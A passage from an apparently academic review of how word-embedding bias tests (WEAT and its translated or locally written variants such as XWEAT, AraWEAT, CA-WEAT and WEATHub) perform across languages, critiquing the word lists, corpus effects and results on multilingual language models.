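The mathematics and science tests hold in English and Spanish, and the mathematics test also holds in Italian. In German, feminine science nouns can lower such a score through grammatical agreement. Puttick, Ikae and colleagues (2025) report in *A systematic review of bias detection methods for non-English word embeddings* that nearly all the Spanish nouns for mathematics, science and the arts are feminine. Agreement would then move both target lists in the same direction and change d less than it does in Polish, which may be why the Spanish scores are high. The Spanish science score still depends heavily on the word list and the text. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan compared science with the humanities in Spanish and got −0.32, almost 1.5 below the score in the table.

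The Turkish scores are the strangest. Mathematics leans towards the female words at −0.88, while science leans towards the male words at 1.72, close to the maximum of 2. Yet both tests compare their subject with the arts, and the two English arts lists share seven of their eight words. Turkish has no grammatical gender, so that cannot be the cause. But it lacks separate single words for many of the entries on the attribute lists. It has one pronoun, *o*, for "he" and "she", and the usual terms for "brother" and "sister" are phrases, *erkek kardeş* and *kız kardeş* (male and female sibling). The scores may therefore rest on a few unusual vectors. Lauscher and Glavaš do not explain the contradiction.

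They explain the differences between languages partly by corpus size. They expected scores to rise with the size of the corpus, because a larger corpus contains more contexts that can express a bias. The Croatian and Turkish Wikipedias are the smallest of the seven and have low average scores, as expected. The German one is the second largest but also has a low average, from which they concluded that German texts are less biased than texts in the other languages. But the low German average comes mostly from T7, T8 and T9. On the other three tests, German averages 1.40, compared with 1.45 in Italian and 1.30 in Turkish. German texts can also contain strong stereotypes that the translated lists miss, and a German study that used its own lists found some.

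*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* revised the Spanish lists to correct literal translations and balance grammatical gender. It replaced many abstract nouns with adjectives that have masculine and feminine forms, so *ciencia* (science) became *científico* and *científica*. This removes the imbalance but slightly changes what the test measures, because the two words can also mean a male and a female scientist.

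### The effect of the algorithm and the corpus

Lauscher and Glavaš also ran all ten tests in English with different embedding programs or texts. Replacing cosine similarity with Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two vectors, barely changed the effect sizes. The choice of program and text made a much larger difference. The first three columns of the table use the same text, English Wikipedia, and the last three use the same program, GloVe.

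| Test | Word2vec, Wikipedia | FastText, Wikipedia | GloVe, Wikipedia | GloVe, Common Crawl | GloVe, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 1.20 | 1.67 | 1.41 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| T2 | 1.38 | 1.55 | 1.45 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| T3 | −0.28 ns | −0.09 ns | 1.16 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| T4 | −0.35 ns | −0.17 ns | 1.36 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| T5 | −0.36 ns | −0.18 ns | 1.40 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| T6 | 1.78 | 1.83 | 1.75 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
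| T7 | 1.28 | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.1 | −0.2 ns |
| T8 | 0.39 ns | 1.30 | 1.28 | 1.3 | 0.6 ns |
| T9 | 1.55 | 1.72 | 1.35 | 1.4 | 0.7 ns |
| T10 | 0.09 ns | −0.61 ns | 1.17 | 1.3 | 0.8 ns |

The race and age associations appear with GloVe but not with the other two programs, although all three processed the same articles. For T10, the gap between GloVe and fastText is 1.78, larger than the gap between English and German on the science test. The seven-language comparison used fastText throughout. Since the race test fails in English with fastText, it might also have failed in other languages, even with suitable names.

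Lauscher and Glavaš suggest that fastText is less prone to bias because it relies partly on spelling. This explanation does not fit word2vec, which ignores spelling but produced fewer significant results than fastText. A fourth program, Dict2vec, also learns from dictionary definitions, yet its scores were as high as the other programs' scores on the five tests its vocabulary covered.

The low scores for tweets surprised the researchers, who had expected social media to be more biased than an encyclopedia. A low WEAT score can result from weaker stereotypes in the text or from noisier vectors. The drop in T1 and T2 suggests noise, since flowers and instruments are unlikely to have less pleasant associations on Twitter.

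### Testing across two languages

A cross-lingual embedding puts two languages into one vector space, so that a German word can have a cosine with an Italian one. Lauscher and Glavaš built such a space for all 21 pairs of their seven languages. They translated the 5,000 most frequent English words into the other six languages, which gave them a dictionary for every pair. They then looked for a matrix W that turns the vectors of one language so that they land as close as possible to those of their translations:

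minimise |X_S W − X_T|², where W is orthogonal

Each row of X_S is the vector of a word in the first language, and the same row of X_T is the vector of its translation. An orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects a space, so it preserves the angles between word vectors within each language. The ordinary WEAT score of each language therefore stays the same.

Lauscher and Glavaš introduce a score across two languages. For example, one test uses the German words for instruments and weapons as targets and the Italian pleasant and unpleasant words as attributes, and another uses Italian targets and German attributes. Each pair of languages therefore has two scores for each test, and Lauscher and Glavaš report the averages over the six tests.

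They conclude that a bilingual space generally scores between its two languages. This holds for 16 of the 21 pairs when the two directions are averaged, but for fewer than half of the 42 individual scores. For example, Italian targets with German attributes score 0.69, below both German (0.92) and Italian (1.17), while German targets with Italian attributes score 1.45, above both.

The two directions differ because the language of the attribute words affects the score more than the language of the target words does. The next table, calculated from the published scores, gives each language's average score as the attribute language and as the target language when paired with the other six languages.

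| Language | Its own score | Supplying the targets | Supplying the attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.56 | 1.21 | 1.46 |
| Spanish | 1.49 | 1.13 | 1.39 |
| Russian | 1.22 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Italian | 1.17 | 0.91 | 1.38 |
| Turkish | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| German | 0.92 | 1.24 | 0.92 |
| Croatian | 0.81 | 1.25 | 0.58 |

Croatian has the lowest score when both the targets and the attributes are Croatian, and the highest when only the targets are. The Croatian words for flowers, mathematics and illness score 1.47 with English attributes. They should score low with any attributes if Croatian text were simply less biased, which suggests that the problem is in the translated attribute lists or their vectors. German is similar, with a score of 1.53 for German targets and English attributes. This is compatible with the grammatical gender explanation, because English words for men and women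 do not agree in gender with German nouns. The published scores are averages of six tests, so they do not show which attribute list is at fault.

### Arabic: programs, dialects and years

AraWEAT covers only Arabic but varies almost everything else. The team translated the lists with Google Translate, and a native speaker of Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, checked and corrected them. Lauscher and colleagues included both the masculine and feminine forms of words such as "engineer" (*muhandis*, *muhandisa*). They left out all the tests with names, including T6, and dropped T9 for the ready-made embeddings because these contained less than a fifth of its words. They did not write separate lists for the dialects because only a few words differed and the standard words were also used there.

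These are the results for six ready-made embeddings. The last four come from a collection called AraVec, which uses two versions of word2vec, skip-gram and CBOW.

| Embedding | Text | T1 Flowers | T2 Instruments | T7 Mathematics | T8 Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastText | Standard Arabic | 0.85 | 0.51 ns | −0.15 ns | 0.05 ns |
| FastText | Egyptian Arabic | 1.17 | 0.97 | 0.65 ns | 0.09 ns |
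| Skip-gram | Wikipedia | 0.27 ns | 0.98 | 0.22 ns | 0.13 ns |
| Skip-gram | Twitter | 1.21 | 0.87 | 0.38 ns | −0.98 ns |
| CBOW | Wikipedia | 0.43 ns | 1.21 | 0.57 ns | −0.38 ns |
| CBOW | Twitter | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.41 ns | −0.49 ns |

None of the twelve gender scores is significant in the expected direction. The science score for skip-gram on Twitter, −0.98, is large enough to be significant in the opposite direction, but a one-sided test reports it as not significant. In both Wikipedia embeddings from AraVec, the test does not find even the preference for flowers over insects. An embedding that misses this association is poorly suited to detecting stereotypes, so its null results on gender are weak evidence that the stereotypes are absent.

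The mathematics list also has a gender imbalance that the translators' care with *muhandis* could not remove. Arabic has two genders and treats the plurals of things as feminine singular, so five of the eight mathematics words take feminine agreement, including the words for "equations" and "numbers". Three of the eight arts words do. In the illustrative model of grammatical gender, an imbalance of that size halves the difference between the means.

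Lauscher and colleagues conclude that Egyptian Arabic shows slightly more bias than the standard language. All four Egyptian scores are higher, but the biggest differences are in T2 and T7, and neither Egyptian gender score is significant. Settings unrelated to dialect can change a score by as much. In AraVec's skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia, the instruments score ranged from 0.66 to 1.19 depending on vector length and whether the program treated common phrases as single items.

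To measure changes over time, they trained CBOW vectors on Arabic news from single years. With 300,000 sentences a year, the mathematics test was never significant, and five of the eight scores were negative. With a million sentences, the scores were 0.08 in 2007, 0.92 in 2009, 0.32 in 2010, 0.50 in 2011, 0.97 in 2015, 0.72 in 2016 and 0.95 in 2017. Only the 2009, 2015 and 2017 scores were significant. The later scores are higher on average, but the fall of 0.60 between 2009 and 2010 is too abrupt to be a change in attitudes. The results for the smaller corpora suggest that WEAT needs a lot of text to detect a bias, so a low score for a language with few texts is weak evidence that its speakers lack the stereotype.

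The abstract of AraWEAT makes a stronger claim, that implicit gender bias in Arabic news rose steadily from 2007 to 2017. The claim is based on a different measure, which uses no words for men or women. An algorithm sorts the mathematics and arts words into two groups by their vectors, and the measure is the share of words it places in the right group. That share rose from 53 per cent, about chance, to 72 per cent. The vectors came to separate mathematics from the arts more cleanly, which could happen without any change in how the news wrote about women.

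### German, French, Dutch and other single languages

Kurpicz-Briki (2020), in *Cultural Differences in Bias?*, adapted T5 to T8 to German and French and applied them to pretrained fastText vectors. She replaced the American names with common first names from Germany, France and Switzerland, and compared Swiss names with foreign ones in place of the American racial contrast. She also removed all pronouns from the lists of male and female words. In both languages, local names were closer to the pleasant words than foreign names were. Adapting the names thus revealed an association that XWEAT could not test. The link between men and careers held in German but only partly in French. The mathematics and science tests were not significant in either language.

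The German figures for those two tests were 0.23 (p = 0.65) and 0.11 (p = 0.83), compared with 0.46 and 0.05 in XWEAT. The two studies translated some words differently and used different training text, but neither found a clear association. Kurpicz-Briki then wrote two new German tests. One used university subjects that in Switzerland are chosen mostly by men or mostly by women, and the other used words for reason and emotion, based on eighteenth-century ideas about the sexes. The effect sizes were 1.74 and 1.43, both significant. These results are hard to reconcile with the suggestion that German text is simply less biased.

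Dutch has no separate masculine and feminine noun classes, so it allows a cleaner test of translation. Chávez Mulsa and Spanakis (2020), in *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings*, translated the lists and adjusted them so that each word still belonged clearly to its category. They left out *zij* and *ze*, which can each mean "she" or "they". They ran T6 to T8 on six static fastText and word2vec embeddings with 100 to 320 dimensions, and calculated p-values from 100,000 random divisions of the target words. They kept the English names in T6, but compiled a list of popular Dutch names from social insurance records for a sentence-based version of the test.

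They conclude that Dutch embeddings contain gender bias and that English methods work in Dutch if the translator accounts for the peculiarities of the language. A common English method finds a gender direction from "he" and "she", but because *zij* is ambiguous, they also had to change this method and use *man* and *vrouw* (woman) instead.

Puttick and colleagues describe adaptations of the test to two more languages. For Swedish, Magnus Sahlgren and Fredrik Olsson took the 100 most common male and female names and the most male-dominated and female-dominated occupations from national statistics. They counted how many names were closer to the occupations of their own sex, which is a coarser measure than d because it ignores how much closer each name was. For Russian, Pestova removed or changed words that are uncommon in the language, dropped the pronouns, and swapped the target and attribute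 lists. Swapping the lists leaves the numerator of d unchanged but changes which words are used to calculate the standard deviation in the denominator, so the effect sizes are not comparable with those of the original version.

### How often do researchers check their translations?

Puttick and colleagues selected 32 studies of bias in European languages published from 2016 onwards, 15 of which use some form of WEAT. German appears in 16 studies and Spanish in 15, while many languages appear once or not at all. They note that translating the English lists is often the first step and that few studies adapt their methods to local culture. They give no figure for how many studies used machine translations without correcting them.

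Its descriptions of individual studies suggest that this is uncommon in published work with WEAT. Native speakers corrected the lists for XWEAT and AraWEAT and verified those of Toney-Wails and Caliskan. They also translated every list except the Tagalog one for Molly Lewis and Gary Lupyan's study of 25 languages. Adapting the lists is also fairly common. Four studies replaced the American names with local ones, and three used words such as "man" and "woman" instead.

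Having one native speaker correct the translations does not solve the problem. *Arma de fuego* passed such a check, as did the Arabic words for "poetry" and "addition". The checker judges whether the translation matches the English word, not whether people would think of the translated word when they think of weapons or mathematics.

Raymakers tried to avoid the problem by translating only two words, "male" and "female", into 26 languages. He used every word in the vocabulary as a target and compared each language with an invented one in which all scores are zero. All 26 languages differed significantly from it, and 16 leaned towards "male". With so many target words, almost any difference is statistically significant. Relying on a single pair of attribute words also brings back the noise that Caliskan and colleagues reduced by averaging over lists. German and Dutch, which are closely related,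 leaned in opposite directions.

Translating the English lists doesn't add contrasts that they lack. *BhashaKritika* (2025), a project that generates training text for Indian languages, used WEAT to check a million Hindi samples in each of its styles, and its researchers wrote their own lists for caste, religion and region.

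## What changes when speakers of each language write the lists?

Native speakers corrected the translated lists for XWEAT, but those lists still started from words that Americans chose. For *The (Undesired) Attenuation of Human Biases by Multilinguality*, España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño (2022) instead asked native speakers to write lists from scratch. Other researchers have added local words to translated lists or written new lists for prejudices that the American tests leave out.

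### CA-WEAT: lists written by volunteers

The English lists for flowers, insects, instruments and weapons draw on examples from college students in Maryland and Illinois, who wrote down as many as they could in 30 seconds for each category. Students in Ohio rated words for pleasantness. Greenwald and colleagues then chose 25 words for each set, and for the objects they wanted unambiguous words that their own students would know. Translation can introduce ambiguity or shorten a list. In the Spanish XWEAT list, "blade" became *hoja*, which can also mean a sheet of paper, and "fiddle" and "violin" both became *violín*.

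España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño had speakers of each language write new lists. In an online form, each volunteer listed 25 flowers, insects, instruments, weapons, pleasant things and unpleasant things (25 of each). They had no time limit, and the words only had to be common in their culture. The task is hard enough that five of the 14 people in a pilot study did not finish it. The collection, called CA-WEAT for "cultural aware", received 112 sets of lists in 26 languages. The researchers discarded nine for poor quality and analysed 82 sets in nine languages. Italian and German have 24 volunteers each, Croatian 12, Spanish 10, English five, Catalan, Russian and Turkish two each, and Arabic one. Many of the volunteers were translation students in Italy or colleagues of the researchers, so they are not a cross-section of speakers.

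CA-WEAT covers only flowers and insects (T1) and instruments and weapons (T2). España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño left out the social tests because they wanted associations that should be equally present everywhere, so that any difference between languages would point to the method. They also kept each volunteer's lists as a separate test, so German has 24 scores for the same vectors. Comparing these scores shows how much a score depends on who wrote the lists.

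### Separating the list from the corpus

España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño used about 1.8 billion words of web text for each language, to match Catalan, which had the least. They trained fastText on each corpus with identical settings and tested the translated lists and the volunteers' lists on the same vectors. The table gives their effect sizes for flowers and insects. Scores for the volunteers' lists are medians, and the English entry under "translated list" is for the original list.

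| Language (volunteers) | One-language fastText, translated list | One-language fastText, volunteers' lists | Nine-language fastText, volunteers' lists | Multilingual BERT, volunteers' lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (5) | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| German (24) | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Italian (24) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Croatian (12) | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Spanish (10) | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
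| Catalan (2) | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Russian (2) | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Turkish (2) | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Arabic (1) | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.3 |

The first two columns of scores differ only in the word lists. The translated list gives the higher score in eight of the nine languages, although España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño found no statistically significant difference between the two kinds of list. Scores varied widely between individual volunteers' lists. For three of the five English speakers, the confidence interval around the score included zero, so their lists alone would not have established a bias towards flowers over insects in English text.

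España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño conclude that one list cannot represent a language. They also write that the original and translated scores always fall within the volunteers' confidence intervals, but in their English results the original list scores 1.3, above the five volunteers' interval of 0.4 to 1.0. One possible reason is that the original lists drew on the answers of many students, which filters out odd choices, while a single volunteer's list keeps them.

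They also report that scores vary less between languages with the volunteers' lists, and suggest that averaging several lists brings the result closer to a universal value. For flowers and insects, the scores do vary less with the equal-sized corpora, where the standard deviation across the nine languages is 0.32 for the translated lists and 0.26 for the volunteers' medians. With ready-made fastText vectors from Common Crawl and Wikipedia, the standard deviation instead rises from 0.22 to 0.31.

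Corpora of the same size can differ in how often the test words occur. In the English text, the pleasant words are almost four times as frequent as the unpleasant ones, and some embedding programs can turn such an imbalance into an apparent bias. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño therefore compared each effect size with the difference between the two frequencies. Across the nine original and translated lists, this difference explained 49 per cent of the variance in the flower scores. When they added the volunteers' 82 lists, it explained 0.1 per cent. For instruments and weapons, the figure fell from 33 per cent to 0.8 per cent. A researcher with only the nine lists could easily have mistaken a coincidence for the cause of the differences between languages.

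Missing words are a separate problem for Arabic and Turkish. The Arabic vectors lack 14 of the 100 words in the translated flower test, and the Turkish vectors lack up to 11, so these scores are based on fewer words.

### Why the preference for flowers fades in multilingual models

España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño made their fastText vectors multilingual in four ways. They aligned each language's finished vectors with the English ones, with and without a dictionary, and they trained new vectors on a mixture of English and one other language or of all nine languages. Their results did not support Lauscher and Glavaš's conclusion that a bilingual space scores between its two languages. With nine languages in the mixture, the average of the volunteers' medians fell from about 0.7 to 0.5, but the drop was not statistically significant.

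In English, this result depends heavily on the list. After multilingual training, the median score for the volunteers' lists fell from 0.9 to 0.1, while the original list's score stayed at 1.3. Training on a mixture of languages also merges words that are spelled the same in each, such as English "pan" and Spanish *pan* (bread), and some lists contain more of these words than others.

The scores are much lower in language models. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño gave each word, without a sentence, to multilingual BERT, XLM-RoBERTa and XGLM, which are all trained on many languages, and took vectors from two layers of each model. The last column of the table comes from the input layer of multilingual BERT, where each fragment of a word still has a fixed vector.

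In some cases the sign reversed, so that insects were closer to the pleasant words than flowers were. The largest reversals are −1.0 for Arabic in XLM-RoBERTa, with one volunteer, and −0.7 for Turkish in multilingual BERT, with two. In the four languages with at least ten volunteers, the medians lie between −0.2 and 0.4 in all the multilingual models. There is therefore good evidence that the association nearly disappears, but weak evidence that it reverses.

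Training on many languages cannot fully explain the low scores, because BERT models trained on a single language also scored low. With the volunteers' lists, the input layer scored 0.1 in German, 0.3 in Italian and 0.5 in Spanish. The scores also fell by different amounts on the two tests. In an upper layer of multilingual BERT, the preference for instruments over weapons still had a median score between 0.5 and 0.8 in the four languages with the most volunteers.

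España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño looked for an explanation in the shape of the vector spaces. Two spaces are isomorphic if the distances between words in one equal the distances between the matching words in the other. A model can join isomorphic spaces without distorting either, but if the shapes differ, it has to distort at least one, which may lose associations. In 11 of the models, they measured how far each language's space was from being isomorphic to the English one. One measure was the Gromov–Hausdorff distance, which captures the largest mismatch that remains when the two spaces are fitted together as closely as possible.

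Effect sizes fell as this distance grew, but the correlation was only −0.29, which leaves about nine tenths of the variance unexplained. The explanation also fails where the loss is largest. The Italian and English parts of multilingual BERT are closer in shape (0.17) than the separately trained fastText spaces (0.25), yet the Italian flower score is 0.4 in multilingual BERT and 0.9 in fastText. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño suggest instead that language models blur the meaning of words by assembling them from fragments, but did not test this.

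### WEATHub: corrected translations with local additions

*Global Voices, Local Biases*, by Anjishnu Mukherjee and three colleagues, covers both social and harmless associations and takes a middle course between translation and local lists. Its word lists, WEATHub, extend the test to 24 languages besides English. These languages include Arabic, Japanese, Korean, Thai, Tagalog, Vietnamese, two varieties of Kurdish, and six languages of India. The team kept the six tests used in XWEAT.

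Native speakers with a college-level education corrected Google's translations of the English words. They added masculine and feminine forms and alternative translations where needed, then five words of their own for each category. The Greek speaker added "anemone" to the flowers, and the Danish speaker added "chamomile" and "rose hip". Most languages had at least two annotators, but some had one.

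Mukherjee and colleagues also compared the human translations with Google's, leaving out the added words. The human versions usually gave larger effects, and did so in all six Korean tests, so the team recommends human translation. This reasoning is sound for flowers and insects, because a better list should detect a known preference more clearly, but it is weaker for the gender tests, where nobody knows the right score in advance. In German, gender bias was significant with Google's translations but not with the full lists, which included gendered forms and local words. The gendered forms may partly explain the lower German score, because mixing masculine and feminine forms widens the spread of scores and so lowers d, as in the illustrative model of grammatical gender.

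Language models have several layers and split words into fragments, so there are many ways to extract a vector for a word. The team compared fastText with nine ways of extracting vectors from BERT. They ranked the methods by "sensitivity", the average variance of the cosine distances between the words within each list. BERT's input layer ranked first and fastText second. For their main results they used the third-ranked method, which averages over all hidden layers and all fragments of the word, because they wanted contextual vectors. A method scores higher on sensitivity when it spreads words out more, whether or not the spread reflects meaning.

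The main model is DistilmBERT, a small multilingual version of BERT trained on 104 languages. The team compared it with XLM-RoBERTa and, where possible, with a monolingual BERT model for each language. The table gives the effect sizes for the three languages they report in full, with "ns" for results that are not significant.

| Language and test | DistilmBERT (multilingual) | BERT for that language |
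|---|---|---|
| Chinese, flowers and insects (T1) | 1.35 | 1.45 |
| Chinese, instruments and weapons (T2) | 1.55 | 1.51 |
| Chinese, names with career and family (T6) | 0.91 | 0.45 ns |
| Chinese, mathematics and arts (T7) | 0.96 | 1.11 |
| Chinese, science and arts (T8) | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Turkish, flowers and insects (T1) | 0.08 ns | 0.69 |
| Turkish, instruments and weapons (T2) | −0.16 ns | 0.53 |
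| Thai, flowers and insects (T1) | 1.06 | −0.63 (significant reversal) |

Chinese and Telugu had significant scores in the expected direction on several tests, while scores in Urdu, Tagalog and Russian were mostly close to zero. These broad patterns depend on the extraction method. Chinese and Japanese scores were strongly positive with BERT's hidden layers but mixed or negative with fastText.

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that models for one language reflect human biases more closely than multilingual ones do. The Turkish scores support this, since Turkish speakers presumably also prefer flowers to insects, but the Thai scores do not. The team explains the reversed Thai score by noting that some people in Thailand eat insects, and prefers the Thai model's result. However, their Thai annotator described eating insects as a common activity without linking it to liking or disliking them.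 The flowers and insects test was chosen because hardly anyone disputes the answer, so a reversed score could just as well come from a poor model or word list.

In the test of mathematics and arts, the team reports that mathematics leans significantly towards women in a Tagalog model, and the annotator partly agreed. However, the ten Tagalog scores they list, one for each extraction method, do not support this. The scores range from −0.65 to 0.84, and the only significant one is positive, meaning that mathematics leans towards men.

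IndicBERT was trained on twelve major Indian languages, but it gave the lowest scores overall when the team compared models in six of them. DistilmBERT, a general multilingual model, gave the highest scores in Telugu and, on most tests, in Punjabi, while the other models did better in Urdu.

### New tests for contemporary prejudices

WEATHub adds seven tests on five subjects. Mukherjee and colleagues drew on research into stigma and discussed the subjects with their native-speaker annotators. They drafted English words with the help of web searches and language models, then kept the ten per category that the annotators thought would work best across cultures.

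| Test | Target words | Attribute words |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Offensive vs respectful words | Female vs male |
| Education | Educated vs uneducated people | Higher vs lower status |
| Immigration | Immigrants vs non-immigrants | Disrespectful vs respectful |
| Ableism, by gender | Insults vs disability words | Female vs male |
| Ableism, by pleasantness | Insults vs disability words | Unpleasant vs pleasant |
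| Sexuality, by perception | LGBTQ+ vs straight | Prejudice vs pride |
| Sexuality, by pleasantness | LGBTQ+ vs straight | Unpleasant vs pleasant |

Words for immigrants leaned significantly towards disrespectful words in ten languages, including Spanish, Italian, Turkish, Korean and Urdu, but towards respectful ones in English and Hindi. Words for educated people leaned towards high status in English, Hindi, Italian, Telugu and Chinese, and towards low status in French, Punjabi and Turkish. The perception test showed prejudice against LGBTQ+ people in Spanish, Persian and Korean. Mukherjee and colleagues caution that such patterns describe the language model and may not match what speakers think.

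Changing the model or the method can change the finding. On the toxicity test, DistilmBERT showed no significant bias in most languages, but in XLM-RoBERTa female words were mostly closer to respectful words and male words to offensive ones. In Chinese, the ableism test gave a significant negative score when each word was represented by its first fragment, but no significant score when it was represented by the average of all its fragments.

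The ableism tests also have a design problem because they compare disability words with insults, and d measures only the difference between the two sets. A positive score on the pleasantness test means that insults are more unpleasant than disability words, which could happen even if the text is full of contempt for disabled people. A neutral comparison set, such as words for people without disabilities, would measure the prejudice more directly.

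### Caste, religion and region in India

In 2022, Vijit Malik and colleagues proposed tests for Hindi that reflect Indian society. Surnames in India often reveal a person's caste or religion, so their tests measure how closely surnames lie to positive and negative adjectives. Mukherjee and colleagues extended the approach to Bengali, Telugu, Marathi, Punjabi, Urdu and English.

With DistilmBERT, Hindi showed the expected religious bias, with an effect size of 0.97 for religious terms and 1.41 for surnames. Most results in the other languages were not significant, and some of the significant ones were reversed, including the religion test in Bengali (−1.18) and the caste test in Punjabi (−1.22) and Urdu (−1.11). The team concludes that the stereotypes in Hindi are not equally present in other Indian languages. The scores could also mean that tests designed around Hindi fit the other languages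 badly, so moving them within India may raise some of the same difficulties as moving the American lists abroad.

The Hindi lists in *BhashaKritika* have about ten words in each category. The caste test sets surnames and names of marginalised groups, such as Paswan and Ravidas, against upper-caste surnames such as Sharma and Mishra. The religion test sets words such as "mosque" and "Quran" against "temple" and "Gita", with adjectives such as "violent" and "peaceful". The others cover region, skin colour (labelled "race") and gender. The researchers trained fastText separately on seven styles of text, all generated by language models, and obtained these effect sizes:

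| Style of text | Caste | Religion | Region | Skin colour | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post | 1.00 | 1.39 | 0.25 | 1.51 | 1.06 |
| Persona | 1.09 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 1.11 | 1.15 |
| Reddit post | 1.00 | 1.24 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 1.21 |
| Story | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 1.06 | 1.58 |
| Textbook | 0.73 | 1.30 | 0.19 | 1.46 | 1.17 |
| Translation | 0.87 | 0.71 | −0.13 | 1.01 | 1.21 |
| WikiHow | 0.56 | 1.73 | 0.32 | 1.28 | 0.92 |

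All but one of the 35 scores are in the stereotypical direction. The researchers give no p-values, but with ten words in each set, d has to reach roughly 0.75 to be significant. Nearly all the scores for gender, skin colour, caste and religion reach that threshold, but none of the region scores do.

Some of these scores are high partly because of how the lists are built. The unpleasant words in the caste test include "untouchable", "of low caste" and "backward caste", and the pleasant ones include "Kshatriya", the name of a high caste. Names of marginalised castes would lie closer to the unpleasant words even in embeddings trained on a neutral encyclopaedia article about the caste system. In the gender test, the family words include "housewife" and "motherhood", and the career words include *sāhab* ("sir"). In the region test, "Adivasi", a term for India's indigenous peoples, is both a target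 word and an attribute word, and a word always has a cosine of 1 with itself.

Hindi grammar causes another error. The gender test lists *uskā* as a male word and *uskī* as a female one, but both can mean "his" or "her" because the ending agrees with the gender of the thing owned. The pair therefore brings grammatical gender into the attribute lists. Having local speakers write the lists helps avoid words that nobody uses, but it does not guarantee that a list measures a stereotype.

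The same lists can still compare two bodies of Hindi text, because any flaw in them affects both. The web pages used as source material scored 1.43 on religion, 1.11 on caste and 1.46 on skin colour, while the text that language models generated from them scored 1.14, 0.71 and 1.29. To reduce religious bias in the textbook samples, the researchers replaced about 20 biased examples for each target word with ones that reversed the stereotype, which lowered d from 1.34 to 1.29. This change is too small to interpret, since uncorrected textbook samples scored 1.14, 1.30 and 1.34.

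A list that suits India as a whole may still miss local groups. *AmchiBias* (2026) studies Goa using pairs of sentences instead of WEAT, and measures how often a language model prefers the stereotyped sentence, with 50 per cent meaning no preference. On caste, five models scored between 53.5 and 67.3 per cent in English. In Konkani, the language of Goa, three of the models scored 51.5, 43.6 and 44.6 per cent. One suggested cause is that Konkani speakers have their own caste terms, such as *Bamon* for Brahmin and *Chardo* for a local caste similar to the Kshatriya. In English, two of the models were also less biased about Goan groups than about groups known throughout India, by 16 and 20 percentage points. A model has little chance to learn a stereotype about a group whose name rarely appears in its training text, so a local list can produce a low score because its words are rare.

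### Cultural fit against comparability

When each language has its own list, a difference between two scores may come from the lists rather than the languages. For flowers and insects in the equal-sized corpora, the median score from the volunteers' lists is 0.6 higher in Spanish than in German, and replacing the original English list with the volunteers' lists moves the English score by 0.4. The effect of changing lists is thus nearly as large as the difference between Spanish and German.

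Translating the lists does not remove the problem, because a translated word can be rarer or more ambiguous than the original. Collecting many lists per language works better because it shows how much of a difference could be due to the choice of words. The interval for the German median runs from 0.0 to 0.9 and the Spanish one from 0.6 to 1.3. These intervals overlap, so the lists from 24 German and 10 Spanish volunteers cannot establish that the two languages differ. A researcher with only one list per language would not know this. However, collecting many lists takes more work, and the category must exist in every language. Flowers meet this requirement, but castes do not, because Italian speakers have no Italian castes to list.

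Prejudices of that kind can only be tested with local lists, and comparisons are best kept within one language, such as between web text and generated text in Hindi. Researchers still have to find out which prejudices matter in a country. The project behind *The BIAS Detection Framework*, which studies hiring software, held workshops in its partner countries with experts in human resources and AI and people from non-governmental organisations. It also used interviews, surveys and published research on local stereotypes.

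WEATHub's lists have a translated core and a local supplement, so a researcher can compute d for the core alone when comparing languages and for the full list when studying one, and report both. If the two values disagree, as the German gender results did between machine translations and the full lists, the result depends on the choice of words and is a weak basis for ranking languages.

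## Does WEAT work on multilingual language models?

WEAT can be run on any model that produces vectors. However, multilingual language models often scored close to zero on the CA-WEAT and WEATHub lists, and some scores had the wrong sign. One reason is that WEAT needs a single vector for each word, while a language model produces many vectors for the same word. Another is that every WEAT score depends on cosine similarity, which can be a poor measure of association in these models.

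### Choosing a vector

A language model such as BERT first cuts a text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one piece, and a rare word takes several. Each piece starts with a fixed vector in the input layer, and every later layer recalculates that vector using the other pieces in the sentence. If a standard BERT model cuts the Turkish word *evlerinizden* ("from your houses") into its four meaningful parts, it has 13 × 4 = 52 vectors for the word, one for each part in the input layer and in each of the twelve later layers.

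To run WEAT on a multilingual language model, a researcher has to choose a layer, a way of combining the vectors of a word's pieces, and the sentences in which the word appears. Ono and colleagues used the last layer. For each test word they drew up to 20 sentences from a text collection, averaged the vectors of the word's pieces within each sentence, and averaged the results over the sentences. Earlier work had found that bias scores change little when 50 or 100 sentences are used instead of 20.

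The 2019 Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), by Chandler May and colleagues, puts each test word into short sentences with almost no content, such as "This is John" or "Lisa is here", and applies the WEAT formulas to the model's vectors for whole sentences. This avoids the need to sample sentences. Wei Guo and Aylin Caliskan's 2021 Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) uses randomly sampled natural sentences. It computes the effect size many times with different samples and combines the results the way medical researchers pool separate trials. The repeated calculations also show how much the effect size varies with context.

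SEAT reaches significance more easily than WEAT because it turns each word into several sentences. If each of eight names appears in five templates, a target set has 40 sentences, and the d needed for significance falls from about 0.85 to about 0.37. But five sentences about John are not independent, so a low p-value in SEAT is weaker evidence than the same p-value in WEAT.

### Turkish models

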